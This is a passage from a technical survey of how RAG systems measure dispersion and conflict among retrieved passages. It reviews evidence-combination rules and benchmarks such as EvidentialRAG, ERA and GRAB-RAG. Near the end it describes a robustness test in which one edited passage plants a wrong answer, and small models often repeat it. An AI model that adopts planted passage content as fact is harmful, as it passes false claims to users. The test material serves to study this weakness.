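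This has the same form as the earlier formula for epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, but with passages in place of models, so it needs only one language model.

Two passages are enough to show the difference:

| The two passages | Probability of 1932 in each | Total entropy | Within passages | Between passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each undecided | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Certain of opposite answers | 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
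| Leaning in opposite directions | 0.9 and 0.2 | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The average is close to an even split in all three rows, so the average alone doesn't show that the first pair needs a more precise source and the second needs a comparison of the two sources.

Reducing each passage to its most likely answer can make vague passages appear to conflict. Suppose three passages give 1932 a probability of 0.55 and two give it 0.45. Counting the most likely answers produces a three-to-two split and 0.97 bits of dispersion, but the divergence between the passages is only 0.007 bits because all five probabilities are close to 0.5. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the count would be the same, but the divergence would be 0.51 bits.

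The calculation is only as accurate as the probabilities it uses. If a verifier's scores cluster near 0 and 1, as the contradiction scores in *ReliabilityRAG* did, almost all the entropy will appear as disagreement between passages, even when the passages are vaguely worded. Passages that don't answer the question should still get the "no answer" label and no weight in the dispersion.

### Weighting the passages

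The weights can also reflect relevance or quality. Suppose a system gives each of the three passages for 1932 a weight of 0.5 because they come from unsigned web pages, and each of the two for 1937 a weight of 1 because they come from the town archive. The totals are 1.5 and 2, or 43% and 57%. The leading answer changes to 1937, but the conflict remains, and the entropy rises only slightly, from 0.97 to 0.99 bits.

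Weights based on retrieval scores could still be high for the repainting passage, because those scores measure relevance. The sufficiency estimates in Li and colleagues' decoding method should give it little weight, but they require one extra run of the model per document.

Giving more weight to passages that make the model more certain can favor a wrong answer. *LODESTAR* (2026) describes a question with ten passages in which the model's answer had the lowest entropy, 0.0013, after it read a misleading passage. The passage that supported the right answer gave 0.0021. The difference is tiny, but a system that keeps the most certain answer would choose the wrong one. *LODESTAR* addresses this by training a piece of text, inserted between each passage and the question, to make the model less certain after a misleading passage.

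Learning from each source's past errors works better, at least on artificial data. *Selective QA over Conflicting Multi-Source Personal Memory* (Yang, Schonlau and Sucholutsky, 2026) simulated 480 people whose exercise, sleep, diet, work and social lives appeared in five sources: a profile, a planner, self-reports, an activity log and a device log. The sources had different faults; for example, plans were optimistic and device logs had missing days.

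| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Majority vote among the sources | About 69% |
| Best prompted language model | 70.0% |
| Best single source for each type of question | 77.3% |
| Learned error patterns for each source | 80.3% |

The majority vote did worse than relying on one well-chosen source, because several biased sources could outvote an accurate one. The best method used questions with known answers to estimate how often each source gives each answer when a particular answer is true. It then combined those estimates into a probability for every answer. This is more flexible than giving each source a single weight. For example, a planner that always overstates exercise by the same amount would get a low weight because it is always wrong, but the system can recover the true amount by correcting for the bias.

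Adding descriptions of the biases to the prompt raised the language models' accuracy by only 0.8 to 5.9 points. The learned method also had a better basis for abstaining, the margin between its two most probable answers. When it declined questions with a small margin, it answered 78.3% of the questions and got 85.3% of those right. The best language model, which decided for itself when to decline, answered 95.4% and got 71.0% of those right.

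Those results depend on having the same five sources for everyone and labelled answers to learn from. A company with a few internal databases might meet both conditions. A web search returns pages from sites the system may never have seen, so it would have no record of their errors to learn from.

### Whether dispersion predicts wrong answers

*SURE-RAG* (Qiu, Han and Huang, 2026) provides a close test of these statistics. The system estimates the probabilities that each passage supports an answer, refutes it or is neutral. A logistic regression then classifies the answer as supported, refuted or lacking sufficient evidence. Its inputs include the strongest support and refutation, the entropy of the verdicts, separate measures of disagreement and conflict, and a measure of retrieval uncertainty.

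They tested the system on 4,026 examples made from HotpotQA questions, then removed one input at a time. The score is macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each of the three labels and averages the results. A perfect score is 1.

| Version | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Full system | 0.895 |
| Without disagreement | 0.906 |
| Without conflict | 0.896 |
| Without retrieval uncertainty | 0.837 |
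| Pooled verdicts only | 0.838 |

Removing the disagreement or conflict measure didn't hurt results. This isn't strong evidence against either measure, because the examples weren't designed to include conflict between passages, so a conflict statistic has almost nothing to detect. Qiu and colleagues created refuted answers by changing the answer and keeping the original evidence, so the relevant passages all contradict the new answer. In the other examples, the passages either support the answer or are neutral.

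The result for retrieval uncertainty needs a different caution because the retrieval scores came partly from how the researchers built the examples. Without those scores, the system did no better than the version that only pools verdicts, so the extra statistics about the verdicts seem to have added little on this benchmark. Replacing the retrieval scores with ordinary keyword search scores gave 0.835.

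For selective answering, the full system did better than simply averaging the verdicts only when it answered few questions. At 30% coverage, 16.4% of its answers lacked support, compared with 25.9% for averaging. At 70% coverage, the figures were 54.6% and 53.5%. The full system also transferred badly to HaluBench, a set of more natural answers with and without hallucinations. Its F1 score for detecting unsafe answers there was 0.33, compared with 0.49 for the best pooling method and 0.74 for GPT-4o.

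Julka tested the support score described earlier on a system that searches a graph of facts taken from the passages. On clinical questions with a deliberately restricted search, the score predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.72. Much of that predictive power came from questions where the search returned nothing. Those questions automatically scored 0.5, and the model often answered them wrongly from memory. Where the search returned passages, the AUROC was only 0.56. With the normal search, 74% of the clinical answers scored exactly 0.5 because no passage supported or contradicted them, and the score predicted errors no better than chance.

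The verifier explains part of this. On another set of biomedical questions, Julka replaced a general NLI model with GPT-4o-mini, and the AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.64 with ordinary dense search and from 0.60 to 0.63 with the graph. But GPT-4o-mini labeled even more passages neutral, so many of the passages were probably irrelevant to the answers.

Even so, verdicts can catch errors that repeated answers miss. Asked which pharaoh the temple in front of the Osireion honours, the system answered "Ramesses II" all five times, when the right answer was Seti I. The retrieved passages contradicted its answer, and the support score was 1, the maximum risk. Such stable errors were common in Julka's tests. The five sampled answers all agreed in 42% of the graph system's errors and 59% of the errors with dense search. The support score was almost uncorrelated with the spread of sampled answers (0.03),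 so the two at least measure different things.

The earlier results for R2C, Soudani and colleagues' method, are more encouraging. But agreement among its reruns depends on the model's reasoning as well as on the retrieved documents, so those results don't show how well comparing the passages' separate verdicts would work.

Kamthan (2026), in *AB-RAG*, tested a measure of agreement with the evidence that takes less compute, comparing each answer's vector with that of the retrieved text. With Claude Haiku, this similarity had an AUROC of 0.35 on HotpotQA and 0.37 on TriviaQA, so wrong answers tended to score higher than right ones. Agreement among three sampled answers reached 0.77 and 0.78 on the same questions. Kamthan attributes the poor result to the difference in length between a two-word answer and a long passage. The scoring may have made it worse, because it required an exact match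 and so counted "Wichita, Kansas" as wrong when the reference was "Wichita", though the longer answer may well resemble the passage more closely.

### Confidence from checked evidence in NTCIR-19

NTCIR is a series of evaluations in which research teams attempt the same search tasks. In one NTCIR-19 task, systems had to answer questions about films and give a confidence for each answer. *BITEM at the NTCIR-19 R2C2 Task* (Knafou, Mottin and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry that calculates this confidence from checked evidence instead of asking the model for it.

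The language model searches the collection, records claims and quotes a supporting passage for each one. A separate program checks that the quotation is real and that it entails the claim. The program accepts an answer only when checked claims from two different passages support it, or when one passage supports its claim very strongly. The confidence in the answer comes from those passages and claims.

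In a single pass, the system answered 58 of 64 questions correctly, but its confidence scores had an AUROC of 0.463, slightly worse than guessing. Of the 13 answers with confidence below 50 out of 100, 12 were correct. The AUROC is imprecise because only six answers were wrong. With so few errors, a measure with no predictive value could easily score anywhere from about 0.25 to 0.75. The result therefore gives no sign that the confidence scores predict correctness, but it can't show that they are misleading.

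Knafou and colleagues conclude that the confidence measured how much the system had read, not how well the evidence supported the answer. The design also made disagreement unlikely to appear. The model recorded evidence to rely on, and it never used its tool for withdrawing claims that later reading contradicted. A system that collects only supporting passages can count them but can't estimate dispersion from them. It would also need verdicts on the passages it retrieved but didn't cite.

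The full system ran three or four passes on each question and hid the passages found in earlier passes from the later ones. Answers based on different evidence could then be compared, though some passes received an answer from an earlier one. Adding up the confidence behind each answer caused an error on one question, where a wrong answer earned 77.1 points from an attempt the program had rejected and 100 from a second attempt it accepted. The right answer had only 100 points and lost. Counting one vote per pass would have produced a tie, and breaking it by the strength of the evidence would have selected the right answer.

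Some passes disagreed even though every claim they recorded was true. On four questions that asked for a number, they gave different totals, such as 5 and 8, because each had found a different part of the list. None of the claims showed that a list was complete. One pass had the right number on all four questions, but the system chose a different number each time.

The task scored confidence with the harmonic mean of the average confidence on right answers and the average doubt (one minus the confidence) on wrong answers. The three distinct official entries scored 0.27, 0.49 and 0.40. Giving every answer a confidence of 50% would have scored 0.50, more than any of them.

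After studying the errors, Knafou and colleagues wrote two new sets of rules:

- For a single pass, the confidence is 100 if the model's longest stretch of reasoning is shorter than the median for all questions, and 0 otherwise. This scored 0.66.
- For several passes, each pass gets one vote, or 0.35 of a vote if it took over an earlier pass's answer. The confidence is 100 if at least two passes reached the chosen answer independently, 50 if several passes proposed answers but no two reached the same one independently, and 0 if only one pass proposed an answer. This scored 0.70.

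The second rule is a simple and sensible measure of agreement across separate sets of passages. But the researchers tested both rules on the same 64 questions they had used to design them. The 0.70 also depends on the confidence given to only four wrong answers, since the rule got the other 60 right. The score could be very different on new questions.

### Links between selected and unselected evidence

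Goswami (2026), in *When Does Evidence-Graph Structure Predict Answer Correctness?*, studies a different signal, based on how the selected evidence connects to the rest. For example, a system asked which country Alice was born in might select "Alice was born in Paris" and "Paris is in France". On the main benchmark, two retrieved facts are linked if they mention the same entity. The boundary cut is the total weight of the links between the selected facts and nearby unselected ones. It is zero if the selected facts share no entities with nearby unselected ones.

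Of 400 multi-step questions from MemoryAgentBench, 71 had a zero cut, and the system answered all 71 correctly. In a rerun, it answered about 56% of all 400 correctly. Because the 71 cases included only 65 different questions, the plausible range for the true accuracy on zero-cut questions is roughly 94% to 100%. The zero-cut questions were mostly not the ones with the highest retrieval scores. Of the 71 highest-scoring questions, only 14 had a zero cut, and the system answered only 68% of the 71 correctly.

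In the bridge example, a zero cut would resemble having only one passage about the bridge. The answering share would be low with no dispersion, which would ordinarily justify some caution. But the benchmark presents its evidence as short facts, so a step may need only one. In a collection of news articles, a lone passage about a major event would be more suspicious.

The cut was much less useful when it was above zero. Goswami measured the area under the curve of accuracy against coverage, which for a random ordering is about the same as the overall accuracy. Among the 246 questions where the system had found a complete chain of facts and the cut was above zero, 63% of the answers were right and the area was 0.60, so ranking the answers by the cut was no better than ranking them at random. Weighting the links didn't help either, since counting them worked equally well.

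Nor did the signal transfer well to other data:

| Data | What joins two items | Area with the boundary cut | Area with the best comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemoryAgentBench | A shared entity | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| LongMemEval | Nearness in time | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| LongMemEval | Similar text | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| LoCoMo | Nearness in time | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| CoDEx-S | Entities and relations | 0.37 | 0.54 |

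Goswami could not reproduce the original CoDEx-S result or properly recheck the LoCoMo result, so the last two rows are less reliable. Goswami did reproduce the LongMemEval results, which are in the same direction.

Goswami suggests that the cut works when links join evidence that should support the same answer, and fails when they join items that are merely close in time or wording. Even suitable links don't mark contradictions, so a large cut can mean that the system left out further support for its answer, which would be a reason for more confidence, not less. A graph whose links mark contradictions, like the one in *ReliabilityRAG*, would measure conflict more directly, but Goswami's experiments didn't include one.

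## Combining verdicts while keeping ignorance apart from conflict

Counting verdicts gives equal weight to every passage that addresses the question, so a vague hint that the bridge opened in 1932 counts as much as a plain statement. Dempster–Shafer theory can assign only part of a passage's weight to an answer and leave the rest uncommitted. It also offers several rules for combining these weights, which differ mainly in how they handle contradictions.

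### Belief masses

For each passage, the system divides a total mass of 1 between the answers that the passage supports and "cannot tell". For a clear statement that the bridge opened in 1932, it might put 0.8 on 1932 and 0.2 on "cannot tell", because the passage could be about a different bridge. For a passage about repainting, it puts the full 1 on "cannot tell".

The masses give a range for each answer's probability. The bottom of the range is the answer's own mass, and the top is that mass plus the mass on "cannot tell". The clear statement puts the probability of 1932 between 0.8 and 1, and that of 1937 between 0 and 0.2. The repainting passage gives both years a range of 0 to 1.

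The full theory also allows mass on a group of answers. A passage that says "the early 1930s" could put mass on 1931, 1932 and 1933 as a group, and none on 1937. *EvidentialRAG*, the main attempt to use the theory on retrieved passages, leaves out such groups, so it cannot record this kind of partial evidence exactly.

### From evidence to masses

Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, give a formula for turning amounts of evidence into masses. They designed it for image classifiers, but it works for any list of M possible answers:

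S = total evidence + M

mass on an answer = evidence for that answer / S

mass on "cannot tell" = M / S

Suppose the candidates are 1932 and 1937, and a passage provides 8 units of evidence for 1932 and none for 1937. Then S is 10, and the masses are 0.8 on 1932 and 0.2 on "cannot tell".

The formula comes from the Dirichlet distribution, which describes how likely each possible set of probabilities is. It has one parameter per answer, equal to the evidence for that answer plus 1. With no evidence, both parameters are 1, and every split of probability between the two years is equally likely. With 50 units of evidence for each year, both parameters are 51, and the distribution is concentrated near an even split. The average probability of 1932 is 0.5 in both cases, so it can't distinguish them, but the mass on "cannot tell" is 1 with no evidence and 0.02 with 50 units for each year.

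The masses also depend on the number of candidates. If another passage adds a third year, the same 8 units give only 0.73 on 1932 and 0.27 on "cannot tell". One wrongly extracted answer therefore makes every informative passage look weaker, including those the system read correctly.

### Two passages that contradict each other

Suppose one passage has 0.8 on 1932, another has 0.8 on 1937, and each has 0.2 on "cannot tell". Multiplying the masses gives four combinations:

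| | Second passage: 1937 (0.8) | Second passage: cannot tell (0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| First passage: 1932 (0.8) | Conflict, 0.64 | 1932, 0.16 |
| First passage: cannot tell (0.2) | 1937, 0.16 | Cannot tell, 0.04 |

The rules agree up to this point but do different things with the 0.64.

Dempster's rule discards the conflicting mass of 0.64 and divides everything else by 1 − 0.64, so that the masses add up to 1 again. Yager's rule, from 1987, adds all of the conflicting mass to "cannot tell". EvidentialRAG adds a chosen fraction, 60% by default, which gives 0.04 + 0.6 × 0.64 = 0.42. It then divides the remaining 0.58 among the answers in proportion to their uncontested support.

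| Rule | 1932 | 1937 | Cannot tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.11 |
| Yager | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.68 |
| EvidentialRAG, default | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.42 |

Dempster's result makes sense if each passage is reliable with probability 0.8 and otherwise worthless, independently of the other. They can't both be reliable, because the bridge didn't open in two different years. Ruling out that case leaves an 11% chance that both are worthless, which is what the rule gives. Yager's rule makes more sense if the contradiction is itself a reason to doubt the 0.8 figures. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) argue more generally in *Every pooling rule has its world* that the right formula depends on what the numbers mean and how the sources are related.

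Sentz and Ferson (2002), in *Combination of Evidence in Dempster-Shafer Theory*, retell Lotfi Zadeh's standard objection to Dempster's rule. One doctor assigns a probability of 0.99 to meningitis and 0.01 to a brain tumour. Another assigns 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to a brain tumour. The tumour is the only diagnosis that both allow, so Dempster's rule gives it a mass of 1. Yager's rule gives it 0.0001 and assigns the remaining 0.9999 to "cannot tell". Sentz and Ferson note that this may also seem wrong, since each doctor considered a tumour a hundred times more likely.

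EvidentialRAG's rule would assign 0.60 to "cannot tell" and 0.40 to the tumour. That is more cautious than Dempster's rule, but the leading diagnosis is still one that both doctors considered very unlikely.

The theory also assumes that the sources are independent. If two passages each have 0.8 on 1932, combining them leaves only 0.04 on "cannot tell". But if one passage is a copy of the other, that figure should stay at 0.2.

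### How EvidentialRAG works

*EvidentialRAG* uses these masses to choose among three kinds of response:

1. It retrieves and reorders five passages.
2. A small model, Llama-3-8B, extracts the answer from each passage and scores the evidence for each candidate. If its output is unusable, the passage counts as almost silent.
3. After merging equivalent answers, the system converts the scores to masses and combines the passages one at a time.
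4. A larger model, Llama-3-70B, writes the response. If the final mass on "cannot tell" is below 0.35, it gives the answer with the most mass. From 0.35 up to 0.65, it reports that the sources disagree and lists the competing answers. At 0.65 or above, it abstains and explains what evidence is missing.

Because the evaluator can process all five passages in one batch, a question takes 2.1 seconds, compared with 1.2 for ordinary RAG.

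The evaluator's extracted claims matched human annotations 91.4% of the time in a check on 100 passages, so its misreadings could create false conflicts here too.

The main test uses a subset of CRAG with unreliable or contradictory passages. The strongest competing method is Corrective RAG, which checks the search results and takes corrective action if they look poor. A response counts as a hallucination if it makes at least one factual statement that the evidence doesn't support. "Conflict reported" is the share of truly conflicting cases in which the response acknowledged the disagreement, summarised both sides and didn't commit to one.

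| System | Hallucination | Conflict reported | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 68.4% | 12.1% | 5.2% |
| Self-RAG | 52.1% | 28.4% | 18.4% |
| Corrective RAG | 45.3% | 35.2% | 25.1% |
| EvidentialRAG | 34.8% | 51.2% | 39.2% |

The system abstained on 5.2% of MuSiQue's multi-hop questions, compared with 12.5% for Corrective RAG, and the two systems' accuracy was within a point, so it didn't become over-cautious everywhere. This result is a little surprising for a method that judges each passage alone.

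### How far the results support the method

Hallucinations fell partly because the system answered less often. A language model judged the responses, and a human check of 200 of them found it slightly lenient. *EvidentialRAG* therefore adjusts its own hallucination rate up from 33.1% to 34.8%, but not the other systems' rates. Before that adjustment, its rate is 12 points lower than Corrective RAG's. If abstentions contain no hallucinations, though, the rate among the remaining responses fell only from about 60% to 54%. The paper denies that extra refusals explain the improvement and cites a rise in "factuality F1" from 38.5 to 47.1, but doesn't define that score.

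The effect of the thresholds is harder to explain:

| Thresholds | Hallucination | Conflict reported | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 and 0.50 | 38.2% | 45.1% | 48.5% |
| 0.35 and 0.65 (default) | 34.8% | 51.2% | 39.2% |
| 0.50 and 0.80 | 32.1% | 48.4% | 28.4% |

As the thresholds loosen, the system abstains less and also hallucinates less, although the paper describes this as the expected trade-off between safety and usefulness. By the same estimate as before, 74% of the non-abstaining responses contain a hallucination at the strictest setting and 45% at the loosest. If a low mass on "cannot tell" marked the safer questions, the strictest setting should have the lowest rate. Either the score doesn't rank questions well on this subset or the table contains an error.

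The paper also makes a small arithmetic error in its refusal F1, which it prints as 71.5. Its refusal precision of 72.5% and recall of 68.3% give about 70.3. The other three systems' figures are consistent. The correct value is still far above the 51.5 for Corrective RAG.

A comparison of combination rules seems to favour moving conflict into "cannot tell". The hallucination rate was 45.6% with Dempster's rule, 42.1% when no conflict was moved, 34.8% when the default 60% was moved, and 35.2% with Yager's rule, which moves all of it. The last two rates are too close to tell which option is better.

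However, the paper mentions no separate thresholds for each rule, and the mass on "cannot tell" is much less likely to reach 0.35 under Dempster's. The two contradictory passages above leave only 0.11 there under that rule, so the system would give a direct answer. In *Neural Networks with Differentiable Belief-Function Layers*, Sulc (2026) compared the two rules on a set of images. On the tenth that people disagreed about most, Yager's rule left about nine times as much mass on "cannot tell" as Dempster's (0.044 against 0.005). But both rules ranked the images by human disagreement about equally well, with correlations of 0.28 and 0.26. Dempster's rule might therefore do much better in EvidentialRAG with lower thresholds.

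The result for no transfer doesn't fit the paper's explanation either. With no transfer, the final mass on "cannot tell" is the product of the passages' own "cannot tell" masses. Dempster's rule divides that product by a number no greater than 1, so its final mass on "cannot tell" is at least as large. Dempster's rule should therefore be at least as cautious, yet it led to more hallucinations.

### One number for two problems

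After EvidentialRAG adds conflict to "cannot tell", it chooses the response using only the total. The two contradictory passages give a total of 0.42. A weak passage with 0.58 on 1932 and 0.42 on "cannot tell" gives the same total if the other four passages provide no evidence. Both cases lead to a response that reports disagreement, although no passages disagree in the second. The model that writes the response also receives the masses and a summary of the evidence, so it might detect this, but its instructions are to explain a conflict.

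Conflict is less easily mistaken for ignorance when the "cannot tell" value is high. With a 60% transfer, two passages in total conflict leave 0.60 on "cannot tell", just below the abstention threshold, so abstention with two passages requires some real ignorance.

The system calculates the average conflict between pairs of passages, but only as a diagnostic. Using this average to choose the response would help separate ignorance from conflict. *Detecting Misbehaviors of Large Vision-Language Models by Evidential Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) scores conflict and ignorance separately for models that read images.

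### The order of the passages changes the response

EvidentialRAG combines the verdicts from the first two passages, then combines the result with the verdict from the third, and so on. The order matters under its rule. Suppose two passages are each assigned 0.8 for 1932 and one is assigned 0.8 for 1937, with the remaining 0.2 in each assigned to "cannot tell".

If the two that agree come first, they combine to 0.96 on 1932 and 0.04 on "cannot tell". The third passage then creates a conflict of 0.96 × 0.8 = 0.768, and both sides are unsure with probability 0.04 × 0.2 = 0.008. The final mass on "cannot tell" is:

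0.008 + 0.6 × 0.768 = 0.47

If the passage for 1937 comes second, the first two leave 0.288 on each year and 0.424 on "cannot tell". The third passage, which gives 1932, conflicts only with the 0.288 on 1937:

0.424 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.288 × 0.8 = 0.22

In the first order, the system reports a disagreement. In the second, it simply answers 1932, from the same three passages.

Situation 4 in the bridge example, with three passages for 1932 and two for 1937, is worse. There are ten possible orders, and with the same masses and the default settings they give these responses:

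| Order | Number of orders | Cannot tell | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ends with 1932 | 6 | 0.12 to 0.34 | Answers 1932 |
| Ends with 1937, but not with both 1937 passages | 3 | 0.44 to 0.45 | Reports the disagreement |
| All three for 1932, then both for 1937 | 1 | 0.34 | Answers 1937 |

So the system reports the disagreement in only three of the ten orders, and in one it gives the minority answer as if it were settled. In that order, the first three passages put 0.99 on 1932. The fourth gives 1937, and the conflict moves nearly half of the total mass to "cannot tell". The fifth also gives 1937, and most of the "cannot tell" mass can support that answer because it doesn't conflict with anything. The system ends with 0.53 on 1937 and 0.13 on 1932. If it combines passages in rank order, as its description suggests, the lowest-ranked passages have the most influence.

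These masses are invented, and real ones may produce smaller effects. When Sulc combined three sources with Yager's rule in different orders, the final masses differed by only 0.002 in total and no image changed class. But average conflict in that test was 0.022, compared with 0.64 for two opposing passages here. On a harder set of images, with an average conflict of 0.144, the difference rose to 0.012.

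For two passages, EvidentialRAG's rule belongs to a family of rules that Toshiyuki Inagaki described in 1991. According to Sentz and Ferson, Dempster's rule is the only member of that family whose result doesn't depend on how the sources are grouped. Yager had already proposed avoiding this dependence in his own rule by multiplying the masses of all the sources first and transferring the conflict only at the end.

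With the default 60% transfer, that remedy gives 0.47 for the three passages and 0.57 for the five, whatever the order. The system would then report the disagreement every time. It also leaves ignorance and conflict as separate totals until the last step, and a system could simply stop there. For the four situations, with 0.8 on the answer in every non-silent passage, the totals are:

| Situation | Ignorance | Conflict |
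|---|---|---|
| 1: all five silent | 1 | 0 |
| 2: one gives 1932, four silent | 0.2 | 0 |
| 3: four give 1932, one silent | 0.002 | 0 |
| 4: three give 1932, two give 1937 | 0.0003 | 0.95 |

The conflict total can rise even when the evidence for the leading answer becomes much stronger. For example, one passage against one gives 0.64, but four against one give 0.80. Like entropy, the total is sensitive to a single misread passage, so a system still needs the margin or the leading share as well.

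### Conflict between the passages and the model's memory

EvidentialRAG assigns masses only to passages, so its combination rule can't detect a conflict between a passage and what the model learned in training. It still hallucinated less than Corrective RAG (38.5% versus 49.2%) on ConflictQA, whose selected questions come with evidence meant to contradict the model's memory. Some of that improvement probably comes from the evaluator and the instructions, not the conflict calculation.

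ERA, the method of Shin and colleagues, includes the model's memory by adding two small output layers, or heads, to the language model. One head works from the question alone and the other from the question with its passages. Each produces Dirichlet evidence for four categories, according to whether the model knows the answer and whether the passages contain it. Adding up the categories gives each head a mass on "supported" (the passages contain the answer), on "unsupported" and on "cannot tell". The conflict between the heads is:

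conflict = memory supported × passages unsupported + memory unsupported × passages supported

For example, suppose the memory head assigns 0.7 to supported and 0.1 to unsupported, while the passage head assigns 0.1 and 0.8. The conflict is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.57. If the passage head instead assigns only 0.1 to each, leaving most of its weight on uncertainty, the conflict falls to 0.08. Ignorance therefore lowers the conflict score, which avoids the confusion between ignorance and conflict in EvidentialRAG's total.

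ERA uses this score in training and not as a rule for choosing a response. The training data pairs a preferred response with a worse one. If neither the model nor the passages have the answer, the preferred response is "I don't know", and even a correct guess counts as worse. Each example's weight in this part of the training is:

weight = 1 + conflict × (1 − passage head's mass on "cannot tell")

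The weight is 1 + 0.57 × 0.9 = 1.51 in the first example, where the passage head assigns 0.1 to "cannot tell", and 1.02 in the second, where it assigns 0.8. The model therefore learns most from cases where the heads disagree and the passage head assigns a low value to "cannot tell".

The conflict score measures how much the two heads disagree, not whether the model's memory contradicts the passages. Suppose the model remembers 1932, but the passages correctly give 1937. Both heads should then choose "supported", the category for questions whose answer the model doesn't know but the passages contain. If they do, the conflict is close to zero, even though memory and passages contradict each other. Shin and colleagues train both heads towards the same category for each question, so a high conflict means that at least one head is wrong. Often that will be the memory head, which has to predict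 what the passages contain without reading them.

ERA still improved results on questions from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and WebQuestions (another set of factual questions). Shin and colleagues compare it with Divide-Then-Align (DTA), which also trains a model on preferred and worse responses but has no evidence heads. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the answer and abstention scores.

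| Model and method | Answer F1 | Abstention F1 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, DTA | 0.422 | 0.517 | 0.465 |
| Qwen3-8B, ERA | 0.573 | 0.520 | 0.545 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DTA | 0.516 | 0.533 | 0.524 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ERA | 0.600 | 0.607 | 0.604 |

For Qwen, nearly all of the gain came from better answers. ERA declined 41% of the questions it should have declined, compared with 48% for DTA, but a larger share of its refusals were justified. Llama improved on both scores. In further tests, removing the memory head greatly reduced abstention F1, and replacing the conflict calculation with a simple learned weight gave the worst overall balance. The memory head and the conflict weighting therefore seem useful, even if the conflict score is only a loose measure of contradiction.

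The "cannot tell" masses that ERA's heads learn may also be unreliable. *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (Shen, Ryu and colleagues, 2024) found that this kind of training produces unreliable estimates of ignorance, which don't disappear even with unlimited data. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) concludes that such estimates are relative, not absolute. They may still show that a model is less sure of one question than of another, which could be enough for weighting training examples, but a fixed cut-off such as 0.35 needs absolute estimates.

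EvidentialRAG avoids this training, but it gets its evidence scores from a prompted model, and a score of 8 units isn't calibrated to any particular rate of being right. The scores correlated well with human rankings of the evidence (0.84), but the masses can still be inaccurate even if the ranking is correct.

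## When the passages agree and are wrong

Low dispersion shows that the passages that answer a question agree, but they may still be wrong. Suppose every retrieved passage that gives a year for the bridge gives 1932. The dispersion is zero whether five historians checked the date separately, five pages copied it from the same source, one carelessly written page gave it and the other four gave no year, or the search missed every page that gives 1937. The answering share would reveal that only one passage gave a year, but no count of verdicts reveals copying or a one-sided search.

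### One wrong passage among silent ones

*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) introduces GRAB-RAG, a benchmark that pairs each question with different sets of five passages.

| Condition | The five passages | Expected response |
|---|---|---|
| Supportive | Passages labelled as evidence for the answer, repeated to fill five places | Answer |
| Degraded | The labelled evidence in three places, and two passages that the search ranked highly but that lack the answer | Answer |
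| Missing | Five passages that lack the answer | Abstain |
| Misleading | One passage edited to give a wrong answer, and four that lack any answer | Abstain |

A program made the misleading passages by replacing the answer with something of the same type. In a passage about who sang a certain song, "Tami Lynn" became "Anne Archer". Another passage named Jaime Jarrín as president of India. Half of the questions came from Natural Questions and half from the multi-hop set HotpotQA, and such a swap was possible for 532 of the 1,000 questions.

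Setiawan ran three small models (Phi-4-mini, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B) under five policies. The table gives averages over the models and question sets. "Correct answers lost" is the share of questions that a model declined to answer under each policy, out of those it answered correctly from supportive passages under the plain abstention rule.

| Policy | How the system decides | Answered, misleading | Answered, supportive | Correct answers lost |
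|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | Answers from the passages only | 58.2% | 91.7% | 0.2% |
| Abstention rule | Abstains if the passages lack enough information | 41.6% | 79.3% | 0% by definition |
| Reasoned abstention | Reasons about whether the passages are sufficient, then decides | 37.8% | 78.5% | 5.3% |
| Memory check | Abstains if the answer differs from a confident one given without passages | 13.3% | 33.4% | 49.8% |
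| NLI check | Abstains if any passage contradicts a confident answer given without passages | 14.0% | 54.7% | 31.0% |

With the abstention rule, the models answered at most 3% of the questions when the evidence was missing, but 41.6% when it was misleading. Of the answers given with misleading evidence, 63% repeated the planted error and only 3% were right. Having the models reason first made little difference, because the misleading passages contained an answer.

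In a sense, a model that repeated the planted error followed its instructions. The prompt told it to use only the passages and to abstain only if they lacked enough information, and by the usual definition these passages were sufficient context. The models also had little knowledge to check the passages against, since they answered only 12% of these questions correctly without them. So the 41.6% reflects the limits of the abstention rule at least as much as a defect in the models. Following instructions doesn't explain the remaining third of the answers, which were neither correct nor the planted error.

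The designer partly decides how far a model should trust its passages. *RAG-Stress* (2026) uses one prompt that instructs the model to follow the documents even if they look mistaken, and another that instructs it to prefer its own knowledge where the documents conflict with well-known facts. The second prompt can help only where the model has learned the fact.

Results with the abstention rule varied widely. Llama answered 74.3% of the misleading cases on Natural Questions, while Phi answered 13.6% on HotpotQA. All three models abstained more often on HotpotQA. Setiawan suggests this is because a swap there often breaks the chain of facts and makes the passage look odd. A simpler reason may be that HotpotQA questions need two passages and the misleading set seems to include only the edited one, so a model could abstain because a fact was missing, without detecting the error.

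Setiawan checked 200 of the swaps and judged 13% incoherent, such as one that replaced the Dutch Empire with a brewery. Leaving those out slightly raised the share of misleading cases that the models answered, so incoherent swaps don't explain the result.

Setiawan tested no model above 8 billion parameters, but other evidence suggests that size alone doesn't solve the problem. In *DRNOISE*, one false document greatly worsened GPT-5.4's performance, though on a harder task. On Han and colleagues' health questions, a single wrong web page halved the accuracy of models with up to 14 billion parameters.

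### Checking the answer against the model's memory

Both checks in GRAB-RAG ask the model the question again without passages. If the model declines to answer or gives a confidence below 50%, the system keeps the answer from the passages. Otherwise, the memory check compares the words of the two answers and abstains unless they mostly match. The NLI check instead tests each passage against the answer from memory.

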